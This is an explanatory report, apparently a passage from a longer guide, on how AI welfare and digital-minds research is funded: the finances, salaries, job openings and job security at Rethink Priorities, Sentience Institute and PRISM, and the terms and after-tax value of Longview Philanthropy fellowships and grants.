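Rethink Priorities' shared operations help its researchers day to day, though they don't fund salaries. The institute has its own finance, human resources and fundraising staff, so a researcher doesn't have to learn payroll law or spend every autumn writing grant reports. It can also legally employ people in many countries. In 2025 it named a member of its fundraising team as the contact for donors interested in Worldview Investigations.

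The central staff, Core Operations, also need funding, and in September 2025 they had enough for ten months. Davis wrote that they had faced extra demands from changing American compliance rules and from the spin-out of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that Rethink Priorities had incubated.

Commissioned work, for which a client pays the institute to answer a particular question, can protect a team more directly, as the global health department shows. In late 2023 that department was the one in trouble. Rethink Priorities warned that, without new funding, the team as it then existed was "unlikely to persist", and it sought $405,000 for a six-month attempt to find new clients. By late 2025 the department had completed 12 commissioned projects in a year for clients including the Gates Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, had hired three researchers,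 and had the longest runway in the institute. Other money also helped, but clients clearly made a large difference.

AI welfare researchers can't easily copy this. Many foundations and governments need to decide which health programs to fund, and some will pay for advice. Few organizations yet face decisions that depend on whether a chatbot has preferences, and those that do are mostly AI companies. In 2024 the institute said most of its worldview research was work it often had to fund itself. Commissions also carry risks. The surveys team takes many private jobs that last only hours or days, and the institute complained that year that relying on them alone would leave the team's funding permanently unpredictable. The global health researchers had plenty of clients, but only 5% to 10% of their time was left for research they chose themselves.

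Moving to another project is probably the AI researchers' best protection. Davis announced an Interdisciplinary Research Hub for 2026, which would assign staff to whatever part of the institute most needed them, without new hires. He said it would formalize something the institute already did. A statistician who worked on the consciousness model could help compare global health programs, and a philosopher could work on the moral importance of different animals. Someone who specializes in examining the internals of language models would have fewer options. A move also requires a project whose donors will pay for the extra person.

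### The 2026 openings

In the spring of 2026 the AI Cognition Initiative advertised two research posts, with a deadline of June 12. Both were fully remote and paid from $75,900 for an entry-level researcher to $125,400 for a senior one. The top of that range is about 62% of the lowest salary Eleos offered its research scientists that year. Someone working for Rethink Priorities from Lisbon or Leeds might still be better off than someone earning a higher salary in Berkeley and paying rent there.

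Rethink Priorities' *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Technical Focus)* (2026) required applicants to be able to run experiments on open-source models without much support and to know methods for examining what happens inside a model. A background in psychology, cognitive science, philosophy of mind or AI safety was a bonus. The person hired would study personas, preferences and introspection in language models, and would have to explain what results mean as well as what the models did. The subject is close to that of the Eleos job, but Rethink Priorities didn't require a record of influential publications and offered an entry-level salary for people starting their careers.

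The other post, Rethink Priorities' *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Economics Focus)* (2026), was more unusual. The researcher would spend most of the first year studying the market for companion AI, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners. They would estimate how large that market might become, who would use the products, whether a few companies would dominate, and what incentives those companies would have to make their products seem human. Knowledge of the AI industry was helpful but not required. The job would suit an economist or market analyst who can make disciplined estimates from poor data.

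The institute sets salaries by a formula and doesn't negotiate them. It offers unlimited vacation, about three weeks a year when the whole organization closes, four to nine months of parental leave (some paid, some unpaid), and a tenth of working time for professional development. Health coverage and other legal benefits depend on the employee's country. It can sometimes sponsor a visa for the United States or Britain.

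Applicants learned less about how long the jobs would last. Rethink Priorities gave the employment type as "flexible" without defining it. The word may refer only to hours, since the institute also offered part-time work at a pro rata salary. The advertisements gave no end date and didn't call the posts permanent. The plan for the economist's first year suggests that the institute expected the job to last at least that long. An applicant would have to ask whether the contract had a fixed term and which grant would pay for it.

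It isn't publicly clear whether the institute filled either post, but it was still recruiting for other roles that summer. Rethink Priorities advertised for a global health director at $154,000, up from about $125,000 for the same position in early 2024. It also sought an AI integration lead, at $132,986 to $146,447, to find out where AI tools could reliably help with its research and operations. The minimum salary for that job was above the maximum for a senior AI Cognition researcher.

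The department's current finances are also uncertain, because the last published breakdown by department was 14 months old by December 2026. The openings suggest that its finances had improved, since its restricted money would have lasted until mid-April, yet it was recruiting two people in May and June. It had probably received new grants or gifts, or managers had decided to use unrestricted money.

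The new posts would have raised the amount the department needed. In 2023 Rethink Priorities calculated that another AI policy researcher on a $69,000 salary would cost $114,000 a year, including taxes, benefits, travel and operations. If those extra costs were still about $45,000 a person, two new researchers would add roughly $240,000 to $340,000 to the department's yearly spending. It would then need to hold about $1.1 million to meet the 12-month target, compared with the $445,000 it had in September 2025.

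### Earlier scares and departures

Rethink Priorities does not appear to have announced layoffs in any year, even when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 deprived it and many similar organizations of money they had expected. That month, Wildeford, Davis and colleagues announced in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* that they didn't plan to dismiss anyone or cut salaries. But they paused most hiring in three programs whose plans had partly relied on FTX funding, and their lawyers were checking whether the institute might have to return earlier donations.

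The institute was better prepared than most to lose FTX's money. It already treated promised cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than other gifts when forecasting income, and in August 2022 its managers had rehearsed what they would do if the money disappeared. The loss mostly hurt people the institute might otherwise have hired.

Staff numbers later fell. The institute expected to have 72 permanent staff at the end of 2023. It hired eight people in 2024 and ended that year with 61, so about 19 left. Some of them may have kept their jobs, because the institute had been moving its AI governance and existential-risk staff to a separately branded project. Others may have resigned. The published totals don't show how many left because a grant ended.

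Rethink Priorities spent about $11.4 million in 2023 and $10.3 million in 2024, then set a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026. The 2026 figure leaves out the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that was due to become fully independent that year. In 2024, 38% of spending went to work on challenges from advanced AI, including the think tank's. The rest of the organization spent about $6.4 million that year, so it was probably not shrinking.

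The staff totals also leave out contractors. Rethink Priorities worked with close to 30 in 2023, to differing extents, and a few dozen in 2024. Any who lost work would not appear in a count of layoffs.

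## Sentience Institute and other organizations with very small budgets

Sentience Institute spent $164,090 in 2024, less than the lowest salary Eleos offered a research scientist in 2026. Its researchers published in psychology, public policy and human-computer interaction journals in 2025. PRISM reported even smaller figures in its official accounts, although it advertised a research post at up to £125,000 in late 2025. At organizations this small, a single donation or resignation can change the work of everyone else.

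### From farmed animals to digital minds

The institute opened in 2017 to study moral circle expansion, in which people extend moral concern to beings they once ignored. It began with farmed animals and added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020, as Sentience Institute (2021) wrote in an appeal for donations. By late 2022 digital minds had become its main subject. A few months later it told job applicants that it didn't expect animal issues to be a key focus for a new hire.

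Sentience Institute said it took up artificial minds as a subject because they could become far more common than biological ones in the distant future, and because few other organizations, if any, were giving priority to their moral and social inclusion. The new subject wasn't an obvious way to raise money, though the timing might suggest a financial motive, since the institute's income in 2020 was less than half of what it had been in 2019. In 2021 the institute complained that its mixture of animals, AI and social change fell outside the scope of many funders, and its income did not return to the 2019 level.

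The known grants also give little support to the idea that funders caused the change. Effective Altruism Funds, which distributes pooled donations, gave the institute $80,000 from its Animal Welfare Fund in 2017 and 2018, according to Leo's online encyclopedia entry *Sentience Institute*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which focuses mainly on humanity's long-term future, gave $50,000 in 2022, more than a year after the institute had taken up artificial sentience.

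The change was slowed by donors who earmarked gifts for work on factory farming. Because of those gifts, the institute kept running its Animals, Food, and Technology survey, which it started in 2017 and was still conducting in 2025. With so few staff, a restricted gift can determine much of what one employee works on each week.

### Seven years of accounts

Siviq's *Sentience Institute Inc* reproduces figures from the institute's tax returns. The runway in the last column is based on all of the institute's assets, some of which donors may have restricted.

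| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end | Runway in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $184,785 | $188,418 | $35,930 | 2.3 |
| 2019 | $311,462 | $192,618 | $154,634 | 9.6 |
| 2020 | $137,812 | $94,613 | $197,833 | 25.1 |
| 2021 | $215,039 | $121,561 | $339,739 | 33.5 |
| 2022 | $210,779 | $171,641 | $310,867 | 21.7 |
| 2023 | $188,945 | $264,043 | $349,145 | 15.9 |
| 2024 | $53,363 | $164,090 | $378,582 | 27.7 |

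Sentience Institute usually asks for money in November. In 2022 it sought $90,000 for its work on digital minds, having spent $154,362 so far that year (Sentience Institute, 2022). In 2023 it sought $150,000, having spent $227,762 so far that year. In 2021 it had estimated that a researcher cost about $60,000 a year, including taxes and operations. At that rate, the 2022 target would have paid for one and a half researchers for a year, the 2023 target for two and a half, and the 2023 spending for almost four.

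The institute's funding appeals make it sound closer to shutting down than it was. In November 2021 it called itself highly funding-constrained, but it ended the year with enough money for nearly three years at its current spending. A year later, after the collapse of FTX, it described organizations like itself as scrambling for funding, and at the end of December it still had enough for almost 22 months. The institute may not have been exaggerating, since some of the money may have been for animal research, and a careful manager doesn't hire a permanent researcher with savings that nobody has promised to replace.

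That caution protects existing staff but leaves fewer jobs for applicants. One hiring round before the 2021 appeal drew 123 applications. The institute would gladly have hired between 5 and 15 of them but had money for one. In early 2022 it received 206 applications for a generalist post and its research posts, and hired three people.

Contributions then fell from $188,945 in 2023 to $46,641 in 2024, which would not have covered even the lowest salary the institute had last advertised. Spending fell by 38%. The institute's assets still rose because its investments gained $140,164. That gain equaled 40% of its total assets at the start of the year, while the main American stock index rose by about 23%, so some of its investments are probably volatile.

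Judging by its accounts, the institute had a further gain of about $113,000 in 2023 and a loss of about $68,000 in 2022. Without the gains of 2023 and 2024, it would have had about $125,000, enough for nine months of spending. The researchers' jobs therefore depend on financial markets as well as on donors.

In 2024, the institute spent $81,805 on salaries and benefits and $53,696 on "activities outside the US". Much of the second sum was probably pay, because the institute had staff in Britain, Greece and Australia in 2023. Together, the two sums would cover about two to two and a half full-time researchers at the salaries it advertised in 2023, including US payroll tax. *Sentience Institute*, a profile in Cause IQ's nonprofit database, lists one employee for 2022, but presumably leaves out staff abroad, since the institute hired three people that year.

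The institute has almost nothing else to cut. In 2024 it spent $4,780 on office expenses, software, insurance and fees, $5,909 on travel, and $17,900 on a line called "research", which may include payments for survey data. If income falls and the institute wants to save a large sum, it has to reduce someone's pay or hours, or employ fewer people.

Outsiders can identify only some of the donors. Cause IQ lists $50,000 from Founders Pledge, $25,000 from the Mercatus Center, and $110,100 from account holders at Fidelity's and Vanguard's charitable funds. With the two earlier grants, these come to at most $315,100, about a quarter of the institute's income from 2018 to 2024. The total may be lower because the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants that other bodies pay, so the same $50,000 could be counted twice.

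The 2024 return also gives some indication of how concentrated Sentience Institute's funding is. American charities of this type must calculate how much of their income over five years came from private donors who each gave more than 2% of the total. For Sentience Institute, such donors gave at least $175,000 of $714,420, or about a quarter. The calculation treats gifts made through other public charities differently, so funding could be much more concentrated than this figure suggests. Applicants can look for the annual returns on the institute's *Transparency* page, though these won't name the donors.

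### The researcher post of 2023

Sentience Institute (2023) advertised a research job at $50,000 to $65,000 a year, or an equivalent adjusted for living costs abroad. The advertisement is undated, but it mentions Bing AI, which Microsoft launched in February 2023. It is almost certainly for the researcher position that, according to the institute, attracted 119 applicants in early 2023. The salary is more than three years old and may not reflect the institute's current pay. Rethink Priorities' entry-level pay in 2026 was 17% above the top of that range.

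The job was remote and full-time, with 28 days of paid leave and flexible hours. Pay within the range depended on the candidate's qualifications and need. The institute could not sponsor American visas but would consider arrangements for people living elsewhere. It offered "at-will" employment in the United States and "permanent" employment in Britain. An employee in Britain would therefore have a legal right to notice and, after two years, to redundancy pay, which an American colleague would usually lack. The advertisement doesn't mention health insurance or a pension.

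The institute preferred applicants with a PhD but accepted research experience from think tanks or freelance work. Applicants had to know at least one of the institute's research methods, such as running and analyzing experiments. They filled in a form, and those who got further had an interview of about an hour and a trial task of at most two hours.

New researchers could expect frequent meetings at first and fewer as they learned the literature. After that they would work fairly independently, with regular check-ins and reviews from colleagues before publication. They would also help choose the institute's projects. This arrangement suits people who already know how to design a study. Someone who needs a senior researcher to read every draft might struggle, because the senior researchers have their own papers to write.

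Staff at very small organizations also have paperwork. Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded Sentience Institute and chairs its board, signed its 2024 tax return as a research fellow and is responsible for its books. The institute classed 5% of its spending as administration in late 2022 and 22% a year later. The 22% was about $50,000, mostly staff time, which would have paid a researcher at the bottom of the advertised salary range. The institute may have changed how it classified its costs, but employing more people in several countries also creates administrative work.

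### The AIMS survey and what researchers publish

The institute's best-known project is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Researchers ask a nationally representative sample of Americans whether AI systems have minds, whether they deserve moral concern, and what governments should do about them. They ran waves in 2021, 2023, and 2025, repeating the main questions to measure change, and in some years added supplements on narrower subjects.

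The main finding is that moral concern for AI rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. It was already fairly high in the first wave, when about 75% of respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 48% agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle. Sentience Institute reports that when its researchers and users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the first results, they guessed too low on 18 of the questions about moral concern and too high on 6.

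ChatGPT was released between the two waves and may have caused the rise, but comparing two dates can't separate its effect from that of other events in between. Questions about "sentient AIs" also require people to imagine something they may not believe exists. In 2023, 20% of respondents thought some AIs were already sentient and 37% weren't sure. A person can agree that a sentient machine would deserve respect without feeling concern for any machine in use today.

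A small organization can afford this kind of research because it needs no expensive computing. The first wave also keeps its value, since nobody can go back to 2021 and ask the questions again. But the cheapest samples have drawbacks. The institute's researchers surveyed 300 people through Prolific, a commercial panel, for a 2022 paper on why some people care more about AI than others. They later suspected that Prolific samples understate public concern.

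Publications matter a great deal to the staff because they can take them to another employer. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, lists five from 2025, each with a different lead author:

- Bullock and colleagues examined how trust in government, in AI companies and in AI systems predicts support for regulation.
- Pauketat and colleagues studied what the public expects of a future with sentient AI.
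- Anthis and colleagues reported the AIMS results from 2021 and 2023.
- Ladak and colleagues compared how people perceive the minds and moral standing of 14 AI and 12 non-AI entities.
- Manoli and colleagues published early findings on the bonds that heavy users form with ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika.

Researchers at the institute evidently get to lead papers, which university hiring committees value more than a place in the middle of a long author list. The institute also encourages researchers to put their data in public repositories, so they can keep using it if they leave.

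Papers can take years to publish, though. The one on the 2021 and 2023 surveys came out in 2025, and two more of the institute's projects, on AI autonomy and digital companionship, were still in peer review when Pauketat wrote in January 2026. A researcher whose funding ends after a year might leave with a preprint and have to finish the revisions unpaid.

### PRISM's search for a research leader

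PRISM's finances are harder to follow because it took over the legal identity of an older British charity, the Economic Singularity Foundation, founded in 2019 to educate the public about AI and work. The charity reported no income or spending from 2020 through 2024. It launched as PRISM in March 2025, with Will Millership as chief executive (Turner, *New Nonprofit PRISM Launched To Investigate AI Sentience*).

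*A Year In Review, PRISM in 2025*, by Chadwick, Alexander and Millership, describes PRISM's first year, funded by seed money from Conscium. PRISM released nine podcast episodes, held a workshop in London for 25 researchers, and published a directory of institutions in the field. Its people also attended conferences in Crete and Berkeley. Yet PRISM reported income of only £16,582 for 2025 and spending of £13,008. That spending could hardly have covered a chief executive's salary as well as the travel, so Conscium or someone else probably paid some of the costs directly.

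On December 1, 2025, PRISM opened applications for one position, either lead researcher or research director depending on experience. The two organizations' advertisements differ in most respects.

| | Sentience Institute, early 2023 | PRISM, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $50,000 to $65,000 | £60,000 to £90,000 as lead researcher; £90,000 to £125,000 as research director |
| Entry requirement | Research experience of any kind | Advanced research training and publications in the field |
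| Supervision | Check-ins and reviews from other researchers | Close work with the chief executive, with wide freedom to set the agenda |
| Colleagues | A small team of researchers | The chief executive and volunteers |
| Expected output | Papers, reports and other formats | A flagship report, plus other research |
| Stated length of funding | None | None |

PRISM gave the dollar equivalent of its lowest salary as $78,000, 20% more than Sentience Institute's highest. Inflation explains some of the gap, and PRISM wanted someone more experienced. But that lowest salary was more than three and a half times the charity's total income for 2025, so a candidate needed to find out who had promised the rest of the money and for how many years.

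The University of Cambridge's *Postdoctoral Research Associate In Digital Minds (Fixed Term)* (2026) offered £37,694 to £46,049 for a project on how people perceive digital minds. PRISM's minimum salary was 30% above the top of that range. But the Cambridge post had a stated term of two years, and an established researcher, Lucius Caviola, led the project. PRISM's recruit would have been the senior researcher from the first day, with nobody above them who could judge the technical quality of the work.

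Authorship at PRISM was also less certain. The main task was preparing a *State of AI Consciousness Report* to synthesize what experts know. Such a report can make its leader well known in the field, but universities may give it less credit than journal papers, and PRISM didn't specify whose name would go on it. The recruit would also publish other research. Chadwick and colleagues mention signed blog posts by affiliated researchers in 2025 but no journal papers, so the recruit would have had to build up PRISM's journal publishing themselves.

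It isn't clear whether PRISM filled the post. Applications closed on January 31, 2026, and PRISM's later advertisements were for a different kind of work. It took applications until April 22 for a Field Building & Ops Coordinator, a mix of outreach, content and operations. That autumn it sought a head of programs to run fellowships, courses and gatherings with Cambridge Digital Minds.

PRISM called itself a research organization when it advertised for the researcher. By December 2026 its home page described it as a nonprofit that helps to build the field, and the flagship report wasn't among the listed projects. PRISM may have failed to find the right person or the money, or it may have hired someone and then changed direction, in which case the researcher's job could have changed within a year. PRISM may still return to its original plan, since its home page mentions plans to expand research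 and two new trustees joined in June 2026, including Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research.

### Survival without promotion

An organization with a very small budget can survive on modest donations. At its 2024 rate of spending, Sentience Institute could run for nearly four months on $50,000, which would pay one Eleos scientist at the bottom of the salary range for three months. The institute has lasted nine years, including one in which its income fell by 56% and another in which it fell by 72%. A larger nonprofit with an office and a dozen employees on American salaries could not easily have absorbed such losses.

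But the institute got through those years by cutting its spending, by half in 2020 and by about $100,000 in 2024. The 2024 cut was roughly the cost of one and a half researchers. It's unclear from the accounts whether people left by choice, worked fewer hours or lost their jobs. For someone who joined in 2023, when spending was at its highest, the institute's long survival was not evidence that their own job was secure.

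Promotion is difficult for the same reason. In its 2023 advertisement, the institute let a new researcher negotiate a job title such as "Postdoctoral Research Fellow", which costs it nothing and may help with a later university application. But raising one person's salary from the bottom of the range to the top would cost $15,000 a year, almost a third of the institute's donations in 2024. With two or three staff, the institute also has few people to manage. PRISM offered a senior title immediately, but its research director would have had a team only if PRISM raised the money to hire one.

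An early-career psychologist may care more about the chance to lead a paper than about the lack of promotion. The institute's researchers have had that chance repeatedly, on a budget that would barely support one senior scientist elsewhere. The job is less attractive for someone who stays five or six years, because each further paper adds less to their prospects while their salary may hardly rise.

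## Independent research on a one- or two-year fellowship

Researchers can also work independently on a fellowship. In 2026 Longview Philanthropy offered individuals up to $150,000 a year to study digital minds, more than twice the top salary that Sentience Institute last advertised. A fellow has no manager and can change topic halfway through. But the fellow also has to pay for conferences, health insurance and tax out of this money, and has no promise of funding after the second year.

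### What Longview offers and asks for

Longview Philanthropy pays its research fellows either directly or through a university. Fellows paid directly receive $80,000 to $150,000 at the start of each fellowship year. Longview suggests they spend 5% to 10% of it on research and conference travel, and the rest on living costs, health insurance and other personal needs. Fellows paid through a university get a salary of $55,000 to $120,000, the university's standard benefits, and a research budget worth 10% of the salary. Either way, Longview pays for a trip to the yearly Mind, Ethics, and Policy Summit at New York University and gives access to computing resources to fellows who need a lot of them.

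Fellowships last one or two years, and two-year fellows must keep meeting the program's requirements to receive the second year's funding. Longview may require fellows to attend its events or have an institutional affiliation. It may also refer someone to a host institution and make the award conditional on accepting the placement. These conditions don't include an output target, such as a number of papers, so the second year's funding may be fairly safe, but it is still worth reading the grant agreement before making a two-year commitment such as a lease.

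Applicants need a doctorate in computer science, neuroscience, a related technical discipline, law, medicine or applied social science. They must have it by September 2027 or the start of the fellowship, whichever comes first, though Longview considers exceptional people with equivalent research experience. Philosophy isn't on the list, even though philosophers have done much of the field's work. Philosophers can apply for Longview's other grants, but Longview is less likely to support purely theoretical philosophy of mind through them. It prefers work on valence, on strategic questions the field now faces, or on how society should respond to AI systems.

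The application is short. Longview asks for a CV, about 1,000 words on possible research directions, a description of the intended results, about 300 words on career goals, and 150 to 400 words on what the applicant would do without the fellowship. It judges applicants on their interest in digital minds and their promise as researchers, and uses the research plan only as evidence of those two things. A fellow whose experiment fails can therefore drop it and try another, which an employee on a restricted grant often can't do. Longview's ideal applicant also understands how digital minds bear on existential risk from AI, so a neuroscientist who has never thought about AI safety would need to read about it to fit that description.

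Longview Philanthropy had offered a similar fellowship in 2025, with lower maximum pay and a narrower choice of disciplines.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stipend per year | $80,000 to $125,000 | $80,000 to $150,000 |
| University salary per year | $55,000 to $100,000 | $55,000 to $120,000 |
| Lawyers and applied social scientists | Exceptional applicants | Eligible on the same terms as technical researchers |
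| Doctors of medicine | Not mentioned | Eligible |
| Research directions | About one page | About 1,000 words |
| NYU summit | Invitation | Invitation and travel money |

The maximum rose by 20% for both kinds of payment, but the minimum stayed the same, so someone just out of a PhD may have gained nothing. Lawyers and social scientists gained more. Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages Longview Philanthropy's Digital Sentience Fund, had hinted at this in a comment on Longview's fundraising post *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). The 2025 round had targeted machine learning and neuroscience, and Freitas-Groff guessed that a later one would give more attention to law and trade.

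By July 2026, Freitas-Groff had become relatively more interested in how society should respond to AI models that have or seem to have moral status, according to *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*. Among technical subjects, valence and preferences seemed to Freitas-Groff especially neglected compared with model consciousness. Freitas-Groff also wanted more work on self-reports and on how trade between AI agents could affect the agents' own interests. Longview issued the 2026 call in its own name, without its two partners from 2025.

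### A $115,000 stipend after costs and tax

The midpoint of the direct range is $115,000. A fellow who spends 7.5% of that on research and travel uses $8,625, which leaves $106,375. A single fellow in the United States who also buys health insurance for $7,500 a year and puts $6,900, or 6% of the stipend, into a retirement account has $91,975 left before tax.

Under Internal Revenue Service rules, a fellowship is tax-free only for someone studying for a degree, and only to the extent that it pays for tuition, fees and required materials. A researcher who already has a doctorate owes income tax on all of it. It's less clear whether the fellow also owes self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare and comes to about 14% of profit. People owe it on income from a trade or from services, but generally not on a grant that requires no services in return. Longview doesn't tie its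 fellowships to particular projects, which makes them look more like grants than fees, but a fellow would be wise to consult an accountant.

The table uses federal rates for 2026 and leaves out state tax. The employee receives the same nominal pay, and the employer also covers research costs, the whole health premium and a 6% pension contribution.

| | Employee | Fellow, not self-employed | Fellow, self-employed |
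|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $115,000 | $115,000 | $115,000 |
| Research and travel | Employer pays | $8,625 | $8,625 |
| Health insurance | Employer pays | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Retirement saving | Employer pays | $6,900 | $6,900 |
| Federal income tax | $16,470 | $14,952 | $6,743 |
| Social Security and Medicare | $8,798 | $0 | $15,030 |
| Left to spend | $89,732 | $77,023 | $70,202 |

The fellow has $12,700 to $19,500 less to spend than the employee. To have as much to spend, a fellow with the same costs would need a stipend of roughly $131,000 or $143,000, depending on the tax treatment. Both figures are within Longview's 2026 range but above its 2025 maximum.

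The self-employed fellow pays much less income tax because they can deduct research costs, insurance premiums and half of the self-employment tax, and can usually take a further deduction for business income. The other fellow generally can't deduct research costs or premiums, and earns no Social Security credits that year. The calculation assumes that this fellow can deduct the retirement saving; if not, the tax bill rises by about $1,500.

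After these costs, most of the gap between Longview's university salaries and its higher stipends disappears. With the same benefits as the employee in the table, someone earning $87,500, the midpoint of the university range, would have about $70,400 left. That is almost exactly what the self-employed fellow keeps from $115,000. The university fellow also has a separate research budget of $8,750.

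Being paid at the start of the fellowship year also complicates taxes. Funders normally withhold no tax from a stipend, so the fellow has to set money aside and usually make quarterly tax payments. The AV Fellowship, an unrelated program with a $20,000 stipend, warns fellows that the money is taxable and they may have to make estimated payments. Someone who leaves a job in September and receives $115,000 in October would owe tax that year on nine months' wages and the entire stipend, and some of the stipend would fall into a higher bracket.

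### Career fellowships and project grants

Longview's career development fellowships are for people who aren't yet ready to lead research on digital minds. They last from a few months to a year and don't require a doctorate. Longview bases the stipend on the fellowship's length, the local cost of living and the person's experience. It doesn't publish a range. Most successful applicants are students who need money for a degree or people who already have a mentor. Longview also considers unusually able people who want time to plan a new organization.

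These fellowships replaced Longview Philanthropy's 2025 program, *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. Both versions were open to civil servants, communications professionals and AI researchers who wanted to explore the field. In 2026 Longview added a list of things the money could pay for, including unpaid or badly paid internships, time off teaching for academics, and stipends between jobs. It also gave priority to people who couldn't easily do the work otherwise.

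The 2026 version favors people already in the field's training programs. One of Longview's examples of a strong candidate is a participant in MATS or the Future Impact Group who wants to keep working with the same mentor. The Future Impact Group also helps Longview review applications. Its staff know their own fellows' work better than a stranger's, so an outsider may need strong references to compete, even if the reviewers try to be fair.

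Project grants, typically $50,000 to $2 million, are harder to get but more flexible. Independent researchers, like organizations, had to submit a proposal of 200 to 1,500 words, a budget, and an explanation of what they would do without the money. Longview considered the project's likely impact and cost, and the applicants' record and interest in the subject. A philosopher without a doctorate in one of the listed disciplines could use this track to pay for a year of work that had some practical use.

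Applicants for project grants choose how much to ask for and can easily ask for too little. Suppose a researcher wants to be employed at a salary of $115,000, with the same benefits as in the table, and a fiscal sponsor will act as the employer for 8% of the grant. Salary, the employer's share of payroll tax, and the pension contribution come to about $130,700. Research costs and health insurance bring the total to $146,800, and the sponsor's fee raises the required grant to about $159,600. Someone who asked for only $115,000 would end up with a much smaller salary.

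### Good proposals without money, and a shortage of people

Applicants can't calculate their odds of success because Longview's announcements of the 2025 and 2026 rounds don't give the number of applicants, the number of awards or the total budget. The 2025 round was the first large funding call for this work, as Caviola and colleagues noted, so there is no older record to use. Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a listing that reproduces Longview's notice to donors, mentions a success rate of 10% to 30%, but that figure is for American federal grants.

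The numbers may be available privately. The Digital Sentience Fund is open to donors who give more than $100,000, and Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds to donors without publishing them. It says this lets it fund riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oli criticized Longview for relying on donors' trust and never trying to let outsiders follow its reasoning. Confidentiality can protect a grantee who works on a sensitive project, but it also prevents researchers from finding out how many people competed for each fellowship.

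Some recipients identify themselves. Austin Meek, a PhD candidate at the University of Delaware and former MATS scholar, has funding from both the 2025 consortium and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. Meek works on both monitoring AI systems for safety and building evaluations for digital minds. This combination fits Longview's stated interest in people who understand both subjects, though one case can't establish what Longview looks for. With two funders, Meek is less likely to lose all support at once.

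The best public evidence about the competition is the $2.5 million of proposals that Longview had vetted but not funded after the 2025 round. At $115,000 a year, that would pay for almost 22 years of one person's work. It seems odd that good applicants went without money, since Longview called talent its top bottleneck in the same notice and, in both rounds, described the small number of people in the field as the main obstacle to progress.

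Much of the explanation is that many of the unfunded proposals were meant to bring more people into the field. According to Granted AI, the opportunities Longview described to donors included training programs such as MATS and the Future Impact Group, and career changes for early-career researchers from those programs. They also included policy professionals in Britain and the European Union, and an entrepreneur planning a new AI welfare organization. More money would help relieve the shortage of people, but only after a year or more of training.

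The people the field lacks also differ from those who apply. Freitas-Groff wrote in the 2025 comment that the field needs technical and policy researchers, engineers and lawyers who "basically don't currently exist in large numbers". A funder can have many applications from promising beginners but know of hardly anyone who could supervise them or run a laboratory. Robert Long of Eleos made the same complaint about talented people he had no time to supervise. Beginners can therefore face fierce competition in a field with a "talent bottleneck".

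Longview directed more than $50 million to all its causes in 2025, about 20 times the amount it lacked for digital minds, but much of that was restricted to other work, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war. For digital minds it could only ask for more money, which was the purpose of the notice, so it had a reason to make the waiting proposals sound as attractive as possible. "Vetted" presumably means that Longview thought them worth funding if it had the money, but they may not have been as good as the ones it chose.

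Potential donors disagree about whether this is a good use of money. Replying to Longview's fundraising post, Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed its AI safety fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund, which Stein-Perlman admitted to not having looked at closely. Stein-Perlman worried that broad recruitment would mostly attract people who study whether today's AIs are conscious and ignore what happens to digital minds in the very long run. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities answered that society will decide the long-run question politically, and that the best preparation is a community with a reputation for good research. If donors side with Stein-Perlman, Longview will have less money for general research fellowships.

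Researchers also compete with other uses of the same money. Freitas-Groff's rough breakdown of recent grants and advised donations was 50% for building the field, 40% for research, a bit more than 10% for work with AI companies and 10% for everything else, which adds up to more than 100%. Some fellowships probably count as field-building, so the share that reaches individuals could be higher or lower than 40%. A $2 million project grant would cost as much as 17 yearly stipends at the midpoint.

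Longview rejected proposals it considered good enough to fund, so a rejection is weak evidence that a proposal is poor. It may be worth sending the same plan to another funder.

### Smaller grants

There are few other funders to try. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, supports many individuals, but mostly for work on AI safety and catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly supports organizations, such as Sentience Institute. Cases of either fund paying an individual's living costs for AI welfare research are hard to find, though a researcher whose project also helps with safety might have a chance.

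Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors choose which to support, has paid for some work on digital minds, but the clear examples are events. Longterm Wiki's *AI Animals and Digital Minds 2025* records $17,000 for an event that year. Manifund also lists $5,110 for Constance Li, who requested the money after organizing a conference and retreat on the same subject in 2024. The two sums would support a fellow on $115,000 a year for about ten weeks.

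Individuals have raised more on Manifund for other subjects. The grants on Longterm Wiki's list include $170,000 to Jai Dhyani for the Luthien project and $4,000 to Tom McGrath to train open-source tools for studying the inside of AI models. Manifund's donors could pay a researcher's salary for a year if enough of them cared about AI welfare. For now, a small grant is more useful for paying survey participants, buying computing time or traveling to a conference than for covering living expenses.

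Mentored programs are a better source of short-term support. According to Longview's notice, MATS and the Future Impact Group connect fellows with established researchers for 3 to 12 months and provide stipends and management. Caviola and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the Future Impact Group's mentors come from Eleos, Rethink Priorities, Anthropic and several universities. By then, New York University's center alone had started three projects with fellows, on embodiment, on how to count digital minds as individuals, and on research ethics. But these programs pay only for training, and participants need a job or another grant when it ends.

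### Working without an employer

Few people have publicly described studying AI welfare alone, but the acknowledgments of one paper give some idea of how much help a researcher needs. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) came out of a Future Impact Group project that paired a fellow with an adviser. The fellow designed the core of the experiments, ran them and wrote most of the first draft. The adviser contributed ideas and revisions at every stage. Two other people checked the main code, and one of them found errors and improved its logic. Two more commented on earlier drafts.

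Five people helped the lead author, not counting the program's staff. An employee at Rethink Priorities can get most of that help from colleagues. A Longview fellow working from home has to persuade five busy people to help for free, or choose a host where such people already work. Such help matters most for experiments, because a mistake in the code can produce a striking result that nobody else has a reason to check before publication.

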